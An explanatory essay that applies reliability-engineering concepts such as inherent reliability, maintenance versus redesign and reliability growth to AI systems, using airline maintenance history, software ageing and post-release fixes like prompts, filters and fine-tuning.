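# Can an AI system's inherent reliability be changed after deployment, or only by design and training?

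## What inherent reliability means and how AI systems are changed after release

In reliability engineering, a machine's inherent reliability is the highest reliability its design allows. Good maintenance keeps the machine near that level, while poor maintenance lets it fall below. Engineers are usually taught that maintenance can't raise reliability above that level, and that doing so requires changing the design. This rule is best known from Nowlan and Heap's 1978 report on airline maintenance.

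AI systems built around learned models fit this scheme awkwardly because developers can change nearly every part of them after release, often within hours and for all users at once. They can change the system's instructions, the software that checks its answers, and the numbers inside the model. Some people regard these changes as patches on a product whose quality was already settled by training. Others hold that each change makes a new design. A third group holds that reliability is a property of the combination of model, software and people, not of the model alone. Much of the disagreement is about what terms mean, and engineers defined several of those terms long before learned models existed.

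### Failure, envelope and evidence

The US Defense Department's 1998 reliability handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a specified interval under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework for AI, takes nearly the same wording from an international standard and applies it to AI systems over their whole lifetime. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, lists performance, time and operating conditions as the elements of the definition. A figure such as "99% reliable" therefore means little unless the task, the time period and the operating conditions are also given.

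Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt this to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and evidence.

Failure is harder to define for an AI system than for a pump, which leaks or stops. Pan and colleagues count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools as failures even if the task gets done, along with correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its support and hands the case to a person, but a customer who wanted an answer may count that as a failure. A system that declines one question in ten, always with good reason, and answers the rest correctly is 100% reliable by their definition and 90% reliable by the customer's.

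Reliability depends just as much on the conditions in which a system is used. *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), describes a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital. It did well on that hospital's images and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The model was the same in all three places, so its reliability can only be stated for a particular hospital.

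Pan and colleagues give an example of how a record can mislead. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo drove far more miles. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593. Disengagements also aren't crashes, and the count leaves out any case in which a car behaved dangerously but nobody took over.

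Pan and colleagues say a developer who changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow should record the change and retest the affected parts, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. Any repair to a released AI system may well improve it, but the developer knows less about the system than before until someone retests it.

### Maintenance and redesign of a pump

The same *MIL-HDBK-338B* distinguishes inherent reliability from operational reliability. Inherent reliability includes only the effects of design and application and assumes ideal operation and support. Operational reliability adds the effects of everything else that happens to the item, including installation, manufacturing quality, environment, and maintenance. Operational reliability, or "delivered reliability" in plainer terms, is what users experience.

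Suppose a water pump can fail in only two ways, through its seal or through something else. (The numbers here are invented.) With correct installation and care, the seal lasts a year with probability 0.92 and everything else lasts a year with probability 0.98. If the two are independent, the pump's inherent reliability over a year is

$$R = 0.92 \times 0.98 \approx 0.90.$$

Now suppose the owner skips inspections and the seal wears, so the pump's delivered reliability, its chance of getting through the next year, falls to 0.75. Maintenance, in this case replacing the worn seal with a properly aligned new one of the same design, returns the figure to 0.90. Redesign could raise it further. If an engineer designed a seal with a 0.99 chance of lasting the year, the pump would reach about 0.97, which replacing seals of the old design could not achieve. Most of the remaining risk would then come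 from the other parts, since even a perfect seal would raise the pump only to 0.98.

The handbook therefore separates maintenance from modification. Maintenance is any work that keeps an item in a "specified condition" or restores it to that condition. Time spent correcting a design deficiency, or improving reliability through design changes, is recorded separately as modification. *The Little Black Book of Maintenance Excellence*, a guide for plant engineers, adds that a "shortcut" repair can leave a pump less reliable than it was before the repair, and that modifications over a plant's life can lower inherent reliability as well as raise it. So the traditional rule limits what can change inherent reliability, but doesn't make it permanent.

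### How developers build a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer runs the model over a broad body of text, compares each prediction with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that piece slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, habits of argument and many mistakes. A model differs greatly from the pump in that no engineer put any of these in by hand and no drawing assigns a job to each weight.

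A pretrained model continues text but does not dependably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers instil these habits in post-training, using examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs (such as code that passes its tests) more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, capability improvements increasingly come from this stage.

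To turn the finished weights into a product, the developer, or a company that licenses the model, adds standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, a search function that fetches documents, tools through which the model can act, and monitors that raise an alarm. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, code and people. Developers deliberately spread their safeguards over these parts. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence in depth, in which safeguards at training, at deployment and in later monitoring limit the damage if any one of them fails.

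A system with so many parts can fail even when none of them has obviously broken. Pan and colleagues imagine an assistant for maintenance technicians. Its search function retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. Each component did roughly what its maker built it to do, so it is unclear which one was unreliable.

### What each fix alters

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues list it among the failures that motivate their work. Suppose a language model at another airline makes a similar error, and the airline wants to fix it. It can choose from roughly seven kinds of post-deployment fix, ranging from one that introduces nothing new to one that replaces the model.

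The airline can roll back the chatbot, that is, reinstate an earlier version that quoted the fares correctly. This may replace every weight in the system, but it only restores a version the airline has run before, including its old failure modes. If the fare rules or the booking software have changed since then, the old version's test results may no longer hold.

The airline can change the prompt by adding a sentence about refunds to the standing instructions that its software places before each customer's question. The model's weights stay the same, and the error is likely to return if someone later deletes the sentence. The added sentence becomes part of the model's input in every conversation, including those about lost luggage.

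An added filter or monitor checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. The airline might catch any answer that mentions bereavement fares and pass the customer to a member of staff. The model would still produce the wrong answer, but the customer wouldn't see it. For agents, systems that take actions through software, Pan and colleagues recommend a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. Its responses escalate from extra logging, to a pause for human confirmation, to blocking the action or isolating the system. Such a checkpoint will still miss some bad actions and stop some good ones.

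Changing a model's retrieval or tools changes the information it receives or the actions it can take. The airline can make the chatbot consult the current fare page before it answers, or withdraw its permission to issue refunds. This again leaves the weights unchanged, along with the way the model handles its input, so it can still misread a correct page. Such changes can make the system much better or much worse. Pan and colleagues point out that an updated document collection or a changed tool format can undermine an otherwise capable model.

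The remaining fixes change the model itself. One is weight editing, in which an engineer calculates a small, targeted change to some of the weights so that the model completes one statement differently, without retraining it on a dataset. Nearly all the other weights keep their values, but other behaviour may still change, because each weight affects a great many outputs.

Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train the model from its existing weights on a small, targeted set of data, such as a few thousand correct answers about fares. Some methods change all the weights slightly. Others need less computation because they freeze the original weights and train a small number of additional ones. Either way, the architecture (the layout of the model's layers and connections) stays the same, and the model still builds on its pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much of what the model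 learned earlier remains after fine-tuning.

Full retraining discards the model's weights, or goes back to an earlier copy of them, and trains again on new or corrected data. The architecture, training method and surrounding software can all stay the same. An airline that licenses its model usually can't do this and has to wait for the developer. In 2019 Saria and Subbaswamy called model maintenance a largely open area. They said it was unclear how to detect that a model needed an update, or how to update it safely without it forgetting what it had learned.

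Depth in this sense, meaning how far into the model a fix reaches, is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. One sentence in a prompt can alter every conversation, while users may find it hard to notice a full retraining on similar data.

### Drift

*MIL-HDBK-338B* defines wearout as a process that raises the failure rate as use accumulates. A model's weights do not wear out as a machine's seals do, because the billionth answer comes from the same numbers as the first. The computers that run the model do age, but an operator can replace them and load the same weights onto new ones.

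Unchanged models still get worse in service. Mishra and colleagues call this a kind of ageing and give the example of a model that judges the sentiment of social media posts and starts to misclassify them as users' slang changes. Such a change in the envelope is commonly called drift. The inputs may change, as when new words appear, or the right answer may change for inputs that look the same, as when an old insult turns into praise. The second kind is harder to catch because watching the inputs won't reveal it, so Pan and colleagues list as warning signs a decline in performance while inputs are stable and errors on a standing set of test cases.

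A system can even change its own envelope. Saria and Subbaswamy mention predictive policing, where officers patrol where the software sends them and record more crime there, which changes the data the software later receives. An agent that keeps a memory between tasks is unchanged only if both its memory and its weights are unchanged, because what it has stored affects what it does next.

Developers usually respond to drift by retraining on fresh data. Suppose the sentiment model was right 92% of the time at release and 84% two years later, and retraining on recent posts brings it back to 92%. The developer has replaced every weight, but users have only regained the accuracy they had at release. In terms of the pump, this looks like fitting a new seal of the same design, although it is the deepest intervention on the list of fixes.

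Restoration and improvement are not always easy to tell apart. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the last. That is an aim rather than a finding, but it means that one round of retraining can both restore the performance lost to drift and improve on the original level. A single score on recent posts can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would run both models on both the old posts and the recent ones. If the new model does about as well on recent posts as the old model once did on old posts, and no better on the old posts, the developer has restored the earlier level. A higher score suggests a real gain, provided that the two sets of posts are about equally hard.

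### What "inherent" refers to, and what counts as a redesign

Two ambiguities affect the whole dispute. The first is about what has the inherent reliability. *MIL-HDBK-338B* applies the term to an "item", which can be anything from a single part to an entire system. This rarely causes confusion with pumps. Installing a standby pump raises the plant's inherent reliability without changing that of each pump.

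With AI, the same two statements become rival positions. If the item is the weights, the airline's filter has changed nothing inherent, whereas fine-tuning might. If the item is the whole system, the filter is a change of configuration and can raise inherent reliability, much as the standby pump did. On a third, narrower reading, "inherent" describes the training method. A method that rewards confident guesses will tend to produce models that guess confidently, so on this reading even a full retraining does not change inherent reliability if the developer uses the same method again. NIST writes of the correctness of "AI system operation", which favours the system reading. But a company choosing between two models to license, before it has built anything around either, has good reason to ask about the weights.

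The other ambiguity is when a fix becomes a redesign. Maintenance restores a specified condition, which for a pump is set out in drawings and tolerances. For a language model, the specified condition could be the recorded configuration, meaning the exact weights, prompt and tools. Only rollback would then count as maintenance, and even correcting a comma in the prompt would be a redesign. If the condition is instead a level of performance, retraining to counter drift is maintenance, but adding a line to the prompt is a redesign if it lifts the system above its level at release. Pan and colleagues take a position between these two. They class retraining, revised policies and tighter checks as repairs, in the tradition of reliability growth, where the failure rate falls as engineers find and remove causes of failure. But they also require fresh testing after each repair, as an engineer would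 for a new configuration. Regulators need to know when a product requires a new approval, so they have had to write their own definitions.

Testing the rule that maintenance cannot raise inherent reliability requires specifying the item and the list of maintenance actions beforehand, then measuring whether those actions take the system beyond the best that the released version could do in the same envelope. The pump example more or less sorted fixes by their results, calling whatever raised the ceiling a redesign. Sorting them that way makes the rule true by definition, so no experiment on fine-tuning or filters could count against it.

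## The case that only design and training set reliability

Airlines once overhauled aircraft parts on a fixed schedule, believing that more frequent overhauls would mean fewer failures because mechanical parts wear out. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report written by two United Airlines employees and sponsored by the US Defense Department, describes how that belief proved wrong. By 1960 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had seen that no feasible change to overhaul schedules would control the failure rate of certain engines. That year the FAA and the airlines formed a task force to find out what scheduled maintenance could achieve.

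United's engineers used failure records to work out, for each kind of component, how likely a unit that had reached a given age was to fail in the next stretch of use. For 89% of the components they studied, this likelihood levelled off after a certain age. Only 6% showed the sharp late rise that people usually mean by wearing out. For the other 5%, the likelihood rose gradually with no clear turning point.

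If a component's chance of failure doesn't depend on its age, replacing an old unit with a new one doesn't reduce that chance. Suppose a component has a 2% chance of failing in the next hundred hours, however old it is. A mechanic who swaps a unit with 5,000 hours of use for a new one leaves that chance at 2%. Overhaul can even make failure more likely, because many complex components fail more often just after installation. Nowlan and Heap attribute the lack of a link between age and failure to complexity. A tyre can fail in only a few ways and its failures cluster around one age, while an engine can fail in many ways, each with its own average age. In one sample of 50 newly installed jet engines, 21 failed within 2,000 hours, and their ages at failure did not cluster around the average of 861 hours.

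Overhaul can reduce failures. For the same type of engine, Nowlan and Heap calculated that removing every unit at 2,000 hours would cut failures from about 552 to 416 per million hours of operation. It would also send some 302 engines to the workshop before they had failed. That is expensive, and overhaul only brings the engine closer to the reliability its design already allowed.

The airlines acted on these results. The original maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled 339 components for overhaul, while the later DC-10's scheduled seven, not including the engine. Mechanics relied more on inspecting parts and removing only those that showed early signs of trouble. Nowlan and Heap report that programmes of this kind did not reduce reliability. The two aircraft differed in more than their schedules, though, so the failure records are better evidence than this comparison.

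These findings support Nowlan and Heap's rule that maintenance cannot raise an item's inherent reliability, which they attribute to its design and manufacture. They write that if too many failures remain after mechanics have done every effective maintenance task, "the only recourse is engineering redesign".

### From engines to trained models

Because the rule mentions manufacturing as well as design, it has an obvious place for training. A model's architecture is its design in the narrow sense, but a network does nothing useful until training has set its weights. The argument for AI then goes as follows:

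1. Training settles what a model has learned.
2. The fixes that developers make after release are small beside training.
3. The failures that remain after those fixes therefore reflect the training, and a developer who can't accept them has to train a different model.

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, makes much of this case in *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024). He writes that a network's fixed structure affects which problems it can handle, but that training introduces almost all of its functionality. The computation for training costs millions of dollars and runs mostly without human input, and people then correct a comparatively tiny number of errors. Boiten concludes from this difference in scale alone that nobody can be confident the corrected model is right. Those who share his view can also cite the superficial alignment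 hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

The rule fits models better than engines in one respect, because an overhaul sometimes improves an engine slightly, while a model reloaded from the same weights onto a new computer has the same failings as before.

It is less clear where training ends. Boiten counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training, among the small later corrections. Developers do much of this before release, so for him the important boundary is the end of the main training run. Placing the boundary at release would be hard to defend. Fine-tuning a model the day before release would produce the same weights as fine-tuning it in the same way the day after, so it's hard to see how only the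 first could set the model's reliability. The argument has to rest on how much a change can do, regardless of when it is made.

### Repairs to a network without separable parts

Boiten has another reason to distrust later fixes. He spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that software meets its specification. These methods depend on compositionality, which means an engineer can understand a whole system from what its parts do and how they fit together. In a conventional airline booking program, for example, one module might calculate fares and another assign seats. An engineer can test and repair the fare module without opening the seat module.

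According to Boiten, a neural network has no such modules, because every computation uses the whole network and its internal structure has no meaningful relation to its functions. Retraining it to correct one error can therefore change its behaviour elsewhere. He thinks new errors are likely and hard to discover.

He adds that regression testing, rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken, is not possible. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a developer can put the same 10,000 questions to the old and new models and compare the answers. However, the developer can't tell which questions the change could have affected. The engineer who repairs the fare module knows which tests exercise it, but a network has no equivalent set of questions.

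Still, reliability is a probability, and a developer can estimate a probability without understanding the parts. Suppose the developer samples $n$ conversations at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 3,000 clean conversations show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Boiten objects that a correct answer from a partly random system shows only that the system can answer correctly, not that it usually will. A large sample meets that objection, provided that future conversations resemble the sampled ones. His complaint that testing is a drop in the ocean is fairer for rare disasters. Showing in the same way that a failure occurs less than once in a million conversations would take about three million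 of them.

Boiten's point about separability is also in tension with the claim that later fixes are too small to matter. If a correction spreads through the whole network, it could do a great deal of good or harm, and the only way to know how far it spreads is to measure it.

Boiten's argument applies to training as well as to changes after deployment, because a network retrained from scratch has no more separable parts than the one it replaces. He accepts this and expects even exponentially more training to bring no foundational increase in reliability. He would like to see networks with meaningful parts, or hybrids that join a network to explicit knowledge or to theorem-proving software, so he is arguing for a change of design in the narrow sense. In the meantime, he would keep current models out of serious applications, except for uses such as weather forecasting, where people expect uncertain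 answers, and limited roles in larger systems that can reliably catch and manage the models' errors.

### Inspection and the source of quality

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming began teaching Japanese executives about quality in 1950. One of his best-known instructions was to stop depending on inspection and build quality into the product (quoted in full in Baudin, 2012). By the time an inspector finds a faulty item, the factory has already made it. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* reproduces a passage in which Deming quotes the quality engineer Harold Dodge: "You can not inspect quality into a product."

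*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, applies this to AI. It classes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluations, output filters and reinforcement learning from human feedback as forms of inspection. The essay argues that inspection works even less well for AI than for cars, because a model can reach hundreds of millions of users within months, and they will enter things no developer tested. Inspectors also can't read most of the internal activity behind a bad answer the way they can see a cracked weld. The essay proposes preventing failures by acting on that internal activity, and promotes a product called ATLAS that is meant to do so, but gives no test results for it. Part of the proposal is to correct the model while it runs, so even this remedy isn't confined to training.

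Reinforcement learning is more like adjusting a machine than inspecting its output, because it changes the weights that will produce the next answer. An inspector who rejects a dented car door leaves the machine that dented it as it was.

The analogy depends on what counts as the product. If the product is the model, its quality is already there at release, as Deming's argument requires. But a released model produces answers much as a factory produces doors. If the answers are the products, the model is the manufacturing process and the filter is the inspector. Deming's advice would then be to improve the model, and managers can improve a factory that is already running. On this reading, Deming gives a reason to prefer changing the weights to adding filters, but no reason to think the weights can't be changed after release.

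Inspection can also help customers even when it doesn't change the process. If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong and a filter stops nine in ten of those, the wrong answers that reach customers fall to 0.2% of the total, although the chatbot itself is no better. Baudin notes that even the best car makers test every engine before it goes to assembly, and that Deming allowed exceptions to his own rule. Hunter recommends using inspection data to see whether a process has gone wrong or an attempted improvement has worked. Remy Wehrung, a reader replying to the Futurium essay in April 2026, argued that mature high-stakes industries tend to combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight. Deming's warning still applies to a developer who only adds filters, because the faults will keep coming and the developer can never remove the filters.

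### Systems that must work the first time

Some failures leave no chance to improve the process afterwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, writes about them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Some of his former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the component for heat, vibration and radiation, but not in the sun's atmosphere, where it had to work.

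Byrnes explains that engineers on projects like this specify exactly what the device must do and in what conditions. They model how it works, from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole, then use laboratory tests to check the models as well as the device. A surprising measurement is a warning even if the device passes, because it suggests that the engineers have misunderstood something. The component for the solar probe worked on its first real use.

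Byrnes expects the same problem with artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do things like found and run an innovative company without help. Developers can test such systems in safe settings. But the systems will have to behave well the first time they could take power irreversibly, because nobody will be able to fix them afterwards if they don't.

Byrnes argues that even if AI improves gradually, developers can't rely on trial and error, because real use will differ too much from any safe test. He suggests that if people feared a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, it wouldn't help to test one at a tenth of the power and work upwards. In an exchange with a commenter, he separates reliability from robustness. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track might work 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language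 models can reach 99.99% on a specific task in a specific situation, but he worries about what happens when the operating conditions change.

This is a better reason for care before release than either the scale of training or the analogy with inspection, but it applies only when a single failure could be irreversible. An airline whose chatbot misquotes a fare, by contrast, can apologise, pay the customer and correct the chatbot. The argument is also about understanding a model, which is separate from training it. Researchers who learned how a finished model works by studying its weights would have some of what Byrnes wants, even if they never trained it again. He says he doesn't know how to reach the level of understanding he thinks necessary.

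Nowlan and Heap thought scheduled aircraft maintenance would probably never prevent the first occurrence of certain completely unanticipated failures, although it could prevent them from happening again.

### Aircraft that improved in service

Nowlan and Heap's report describes what airlines did after such a first failure, and this is the part of it hardest to reconcile with the view that release fixes reliability. About a year after the Pratt & Whitney JT4 engine entered service, it suffered two critical failures within three months. Investigators traced both to wear on one set of turbine blades. Mechanics began checking engines frequently for loose blades and removed many of the engines, which prevented any more such failures in use. Meanwhile the blade was being redesigned, and airlines began fitting the new version to existing engines the following year. As the modified engines entered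 service, mechanics found fewer and fewer loose blades. About three years after the original failures, they stopped the special inspections.

One airline had authorised 1,781 design changes to its Boeing 747 fleet by April 1976, six years after the first of those aircraft entered service. It made 895 of the changes because of unsatisfactory reliability. Nowlan and Heap regard such improvement as a normal part of developing any complex equipment.

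Those who hold that only design matters can reply that the inspections were maintenance, which just kept worn blades from causing accidents. They count the new blade as a redesign, even though mechanics fitted it to engines that had already flown. Nowlan and Heap would agree, since they say that redesign is the way to raise inherent reliability.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that inherent reliability can change after deployment, and claims only that the change must be a redesign. Retraining or fine-tuning a released AI model could count as redesign. Critics who reject either one have to show that it is more like the blade inspection than the new blade, and can't rely only on the fact that it happens after release.

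They might try to show this by pointing to what the engineers knew. Investigators of the JT4 had found the worn part and could replace it, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model on corrected answers may know only which answers were wrong. Boiten's account of networks explains why this difference is hard to remove. But knowing which part was at fault didn't guarantee success for engineers either. Nowlan and Heap warn that a redesign can take several attempts over two or three years, and that curing one failure mode may expose another.

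Developers can also copy the airlines' caution. Suppose an airline's chatbot has a filter for wrong fare answers, and the developer then fine-tunes the model to stop producing them. The airline can leave the filter on, count how often it catches an error, and remove it only after the count has stayed near zero for long enough. If the filter can recognise any new forms the error takes, this would show whether the fine-tuning had fixed the error, without anyone having to find the responsible weights. It would not reveal new errors on other subjects.

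Some remedies make a system safer to use without making it more reliable. On one aircraft, a disk in the engine's compressor was failing early, and mechanics could not inspect for the problem. Pilots were told to hold the aircraft still at the end of the runway while they applied take-off power. The stress on the disk was greatest then, so a weak disk would probably break on the ground, where the failure was expensive but not critical. An airline does something similar when it stops its chatbot from discussing refunds.

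A more defensible version of the view is that design and training set the level at which later improvement stalls. Nowlan and Heap give the example of an engine that starts with 2 failures per thousand hours and will eventually reach 0.3. The difference of 1.7 is what they call the improvable failure rate, and they found that in many cases it shrinks by a constant percentage each year, by as much as 40% for airline engines. At that pace the failure rate after $t$ years is

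$$\lambda(t) = 0.3 + 1.7 \times 0.6^{\,t},$$

which gives 1.32 after one year, 0.67 after three and 0.43 after five. Real engines are less smooth. A forecast made in 1965 for one engine held up well until 1968, when a new failure mode became dominant and took nearly three years to resolve.

The engine levels off at 0.3 partly for economic reasons. A few causes often produce most of the failures in new equipment. Once engineers have fixed those, many causes remain, but each is too rare to justify the cost of removing it. Similarly, a small fix to a model can achieve a lot when one cause produces many of its errors. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors in 10,000 conversations and 60 of them involve bereavement fares. A fix that removes nine-tenths of the fare errors, without causing others, would bring the total down to 46, even if it took far less work than training. If the 100 errors instead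 had 100 unrelated causes, fixing one cause would remove at most one error, and the developer would have much better reason to train a different model.

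## The case that every change to a model is a redesign

A mechanic can repair an engine without changing its design by replacing a worn part with an identical one. Program code can't be repaired this way because it doesn't wear out. If a booking program miscalculates a fare, the error has been there since a programmer wrote the faulty line, and a fresh copy would contain it too. To fix it, someone has to write different code, which changes the design.

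The same reasoning applies to a model's weights, which don't wear out either and are the same in every copy. On this view, nobody can maintain weights the way a mechanic maintains a machine, because any change to them makes a new design, which may be more or less reliable than the old one. Nowlan and Heap's rule that only redesign can raise inherent reliability would still hold, but a developer could redesign a model at any time after release.

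### Redesign under the name of maintenance

The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes also known as MIL-HDBK-189C, distinguishes repairs from fixes. A repair refurbishes a failed part or replaces it with an identical one. A fix changes the item's design, manufacture, or operating and maintenance procedures to make it more reliable. Replacing faulty code with identical code would achieve nothing, so correcting code is always a fix.

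Programmers nonetheless call this work maintenance. Swanson (1976), in *The Dimensions of Maintenance*, divided it into three types that the profession still uses. Corrective maintenance removes faults, such as the miscalculated fare. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change, for example when a government introduces a new ticket tax. Perfective maintenance improves a program that already works, perhaps by making it faster. All three alter the code, so a reliability engineer would call them redesign. Some software engineers agree. They regard maintenance as continued development with the existing program as an extra constraint, according to *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in SWEBOK, a guide to the profession's accepted knowledge. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, reported that maintenance took about 70% of US spending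 on programs in 1977.

In his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas imagined a colleague objecting to the title on the grounds that software is mathematics and mathematics doesn't decay, so a program that is wrong in a hundred years must have been wrong when somebody wrote it. Parnas thought this was true but "not really relevant". A program he had written in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would use it, because users had come to expect more. Lehman had already stated this as a law. In the version Rickard gives in *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program in use keeps changing or decaying until its owners judge it cheaper to replace it with a new version.

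Parnas blamed a second kind of ageing on changes to the program, and called it "ignorant surgery". The designer of a program usually has a simple concept in mind, which later programmers can use to work out where to make a change and what else it will affect. Programmers who don't know the concept add code that violates it. Anyone who wants to understand the program must then learn both the original rules and the exceptions, and after enough changes nobody understands it. According to Parnas, observers in the industry's early years documented cases where correcting an error introduced more than one new error on average. Every attempt to lower the failure rate raised it, and often the owners could only abandon the program or stop correcting it. He didn't name these programs, so it's hard to tell how common they were.

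### The same procedure before and after release

Developers train a network by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training software works out how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the full set of weights after $k$ steps, $L$ is the error on the batch, $\nabla L$ lists how fast that error changes with each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

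Pretraining and fine-tuning both apply this rule, though fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps, and the rule doesn't depend on the release date. Suppose a developer trains a model for a million steps, releases it by copying the weights to computers that customers can reach, and trains it for two thousand more steps after customers complain about fares. If the first million steps were design, it's hard to see why the next two thousand should count as maintenance.

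Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but it doesn't necessarily change a model as much. Two thousand extra training steps might leave most of what the model had learned in place, in which case fine-tuning would be a limited redesign.

Release still matters in practice. Once customers rely on the model, a bad redesign does more harm. The developer also receives records of real failures, which make it easier to redesign the model well.

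Some practitioners already retrain models to give them abilities they never had. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four researchers with experience of this work. One had found a model especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so the researcher collected more data containing many such names and retrained the model. This case fits the redesign view well because the weakness came from the original training data, and correcting it would have made the model better at identifying those names than it was originally. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such retraining is.

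Parnas's warning about ignorant surgery applies, if anything, more strongly to weights than to code. He advised programmers to predict what was likely to change and confine it to a small part of the program. An airline can do this outside the model by keeping its fares in a document that the chatbot consults. It can't do this within the weights if Boiten is right that networks have no separable parts. Also, nobody wrote down a design concept for the weights that a person fine-tuning them could learn.

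In one respect, though, the developer of a model is better off than Parnas's programmers, whose changes piled up. After ten corrections, a developer who has kept the original weights can return to them and fine-tune once on the examples from all ten, so the tenth fix doesn't inherit the damage done by the other nine. Prompts are more likely to age in the way Parnas described. Staff add an exception for bereavement fares, then another for refunds, and after a year nobody remembers why many of the instructions are there.

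### Forecasting what a fix will achieve

Engineers correcting a prototype use reliability growth models to forecast how much better the next version will be. The Department of Defense handbook, which is meant for systems still in development, separates failure modes that managers decide to leave alone (A-modes) from those that engineers will correct once they find them (B-modes). Managers might leave a failure mode alone because it arises in a purchased component, for instance. For an airline that licenses a language model, a flaw in the weights may well be an A-mode.

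A fix rarely removes a failure mode entirely, so engineers estimate its effectiveness, $d$, as a fraction from 0 to 1. A fix with an effectiveness of 0.7 leaves 30% of the mode's failures. A simple forecast for an AI system is then

$$\lambda_{\text{after}} = \lambda_{\text{left}} + (1-d)\,\lambda_{\text{treated}} + \lambda_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{left}}$ is the rate of failures from modes that the developer hasn't found or hasn't treated, $\lambda_{\text{treated}}$ is the original rate of the treated modes, and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is the rate of failures that the fix introduces.

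Suppose a chatbot fails 10 times per 1,000 tasks, and 4 of those failures belong to modes that the developer treats with an effectiveness of 0.7. If the fix has no side effects, the rate falls to

$$6 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0 = 7.2.$$

If the fix also introduces 1 new failure per 1,000 tasks, the rate is 8.2, and more than a third of the benefit is lost. With 2.8 new failures the rate is back at 10, and with any more the change makes the chatbot less reliable, as happened with the programs Parnas described. Even a perfect fix without side effects leaves 6 failures per 1,000. To get below that, the developer has to treat other failure modes, and may have to find them first.

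The handbook's own formula is slightly different:

$$\rho = \lambda_A + \sum_i (1-d_i)\,\lambda_i + \mu_d\,h.$$

The first term is the failure rate from A-modes. The sum treats every B-mode as fixed, including those nobody has found yet, so the last term adds back what the sum wrongly subtracted for the unseen modes. This term is the product of $h$, the rate at which engineers are still finding new B-modes, and $\mu_d$, the average effectiveness of the fixes. Combining the A-modes with the unseen B-modes gives the simple formula without $\lambda_{\text{new}}$. The handbook omits $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ because its projection models assume that fixes introduce no new failure modes.

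A simulated test in the handbook shows how much the unseen modes can matter. The system failed 42 times in 400 hours, or 105 times per thousand hours. Ten failures came from A-modes and 32 from 16 different B-modes. Given the assessed effectiveness of each fix, the B-mode failures would fall to about 7.8 in another test of the same length. Adding the ten A-mode failures gives a forecast of about 45 failures per thousand hours. Including the term for unseen modes raises the forecast to about 68.

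The lower forecast is wrong because a short test overstates the failure rates of the modes it reveals. A mode that causes one failure per thousand hours probably won't appear in a 400-hour test, but if it appears once, its measured rate will be one failure per 400 hours. A developer makes the same mistake by fixing every complaint in last month's records and then subtracting those complaints from last month's total. In the chatbot example, the 4 must be the true rate of the treated modes, which a fresh sample would estimate better than the sample that revealed them.

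The figure of 45 estimates the lowest rate the engineers could reach if they went on testing forever, found every B-mode, and fixed the rest as well as they had fixed the first 16. The Department of Defense calls the corresponding reliability the growth potential. It depends on the system's design, on which modes managers choose to correct, and on how well the fixes work. So even a programme made up entirely of redesigns has a limit on the reliability it can reach, though better fixes would raise that limit.

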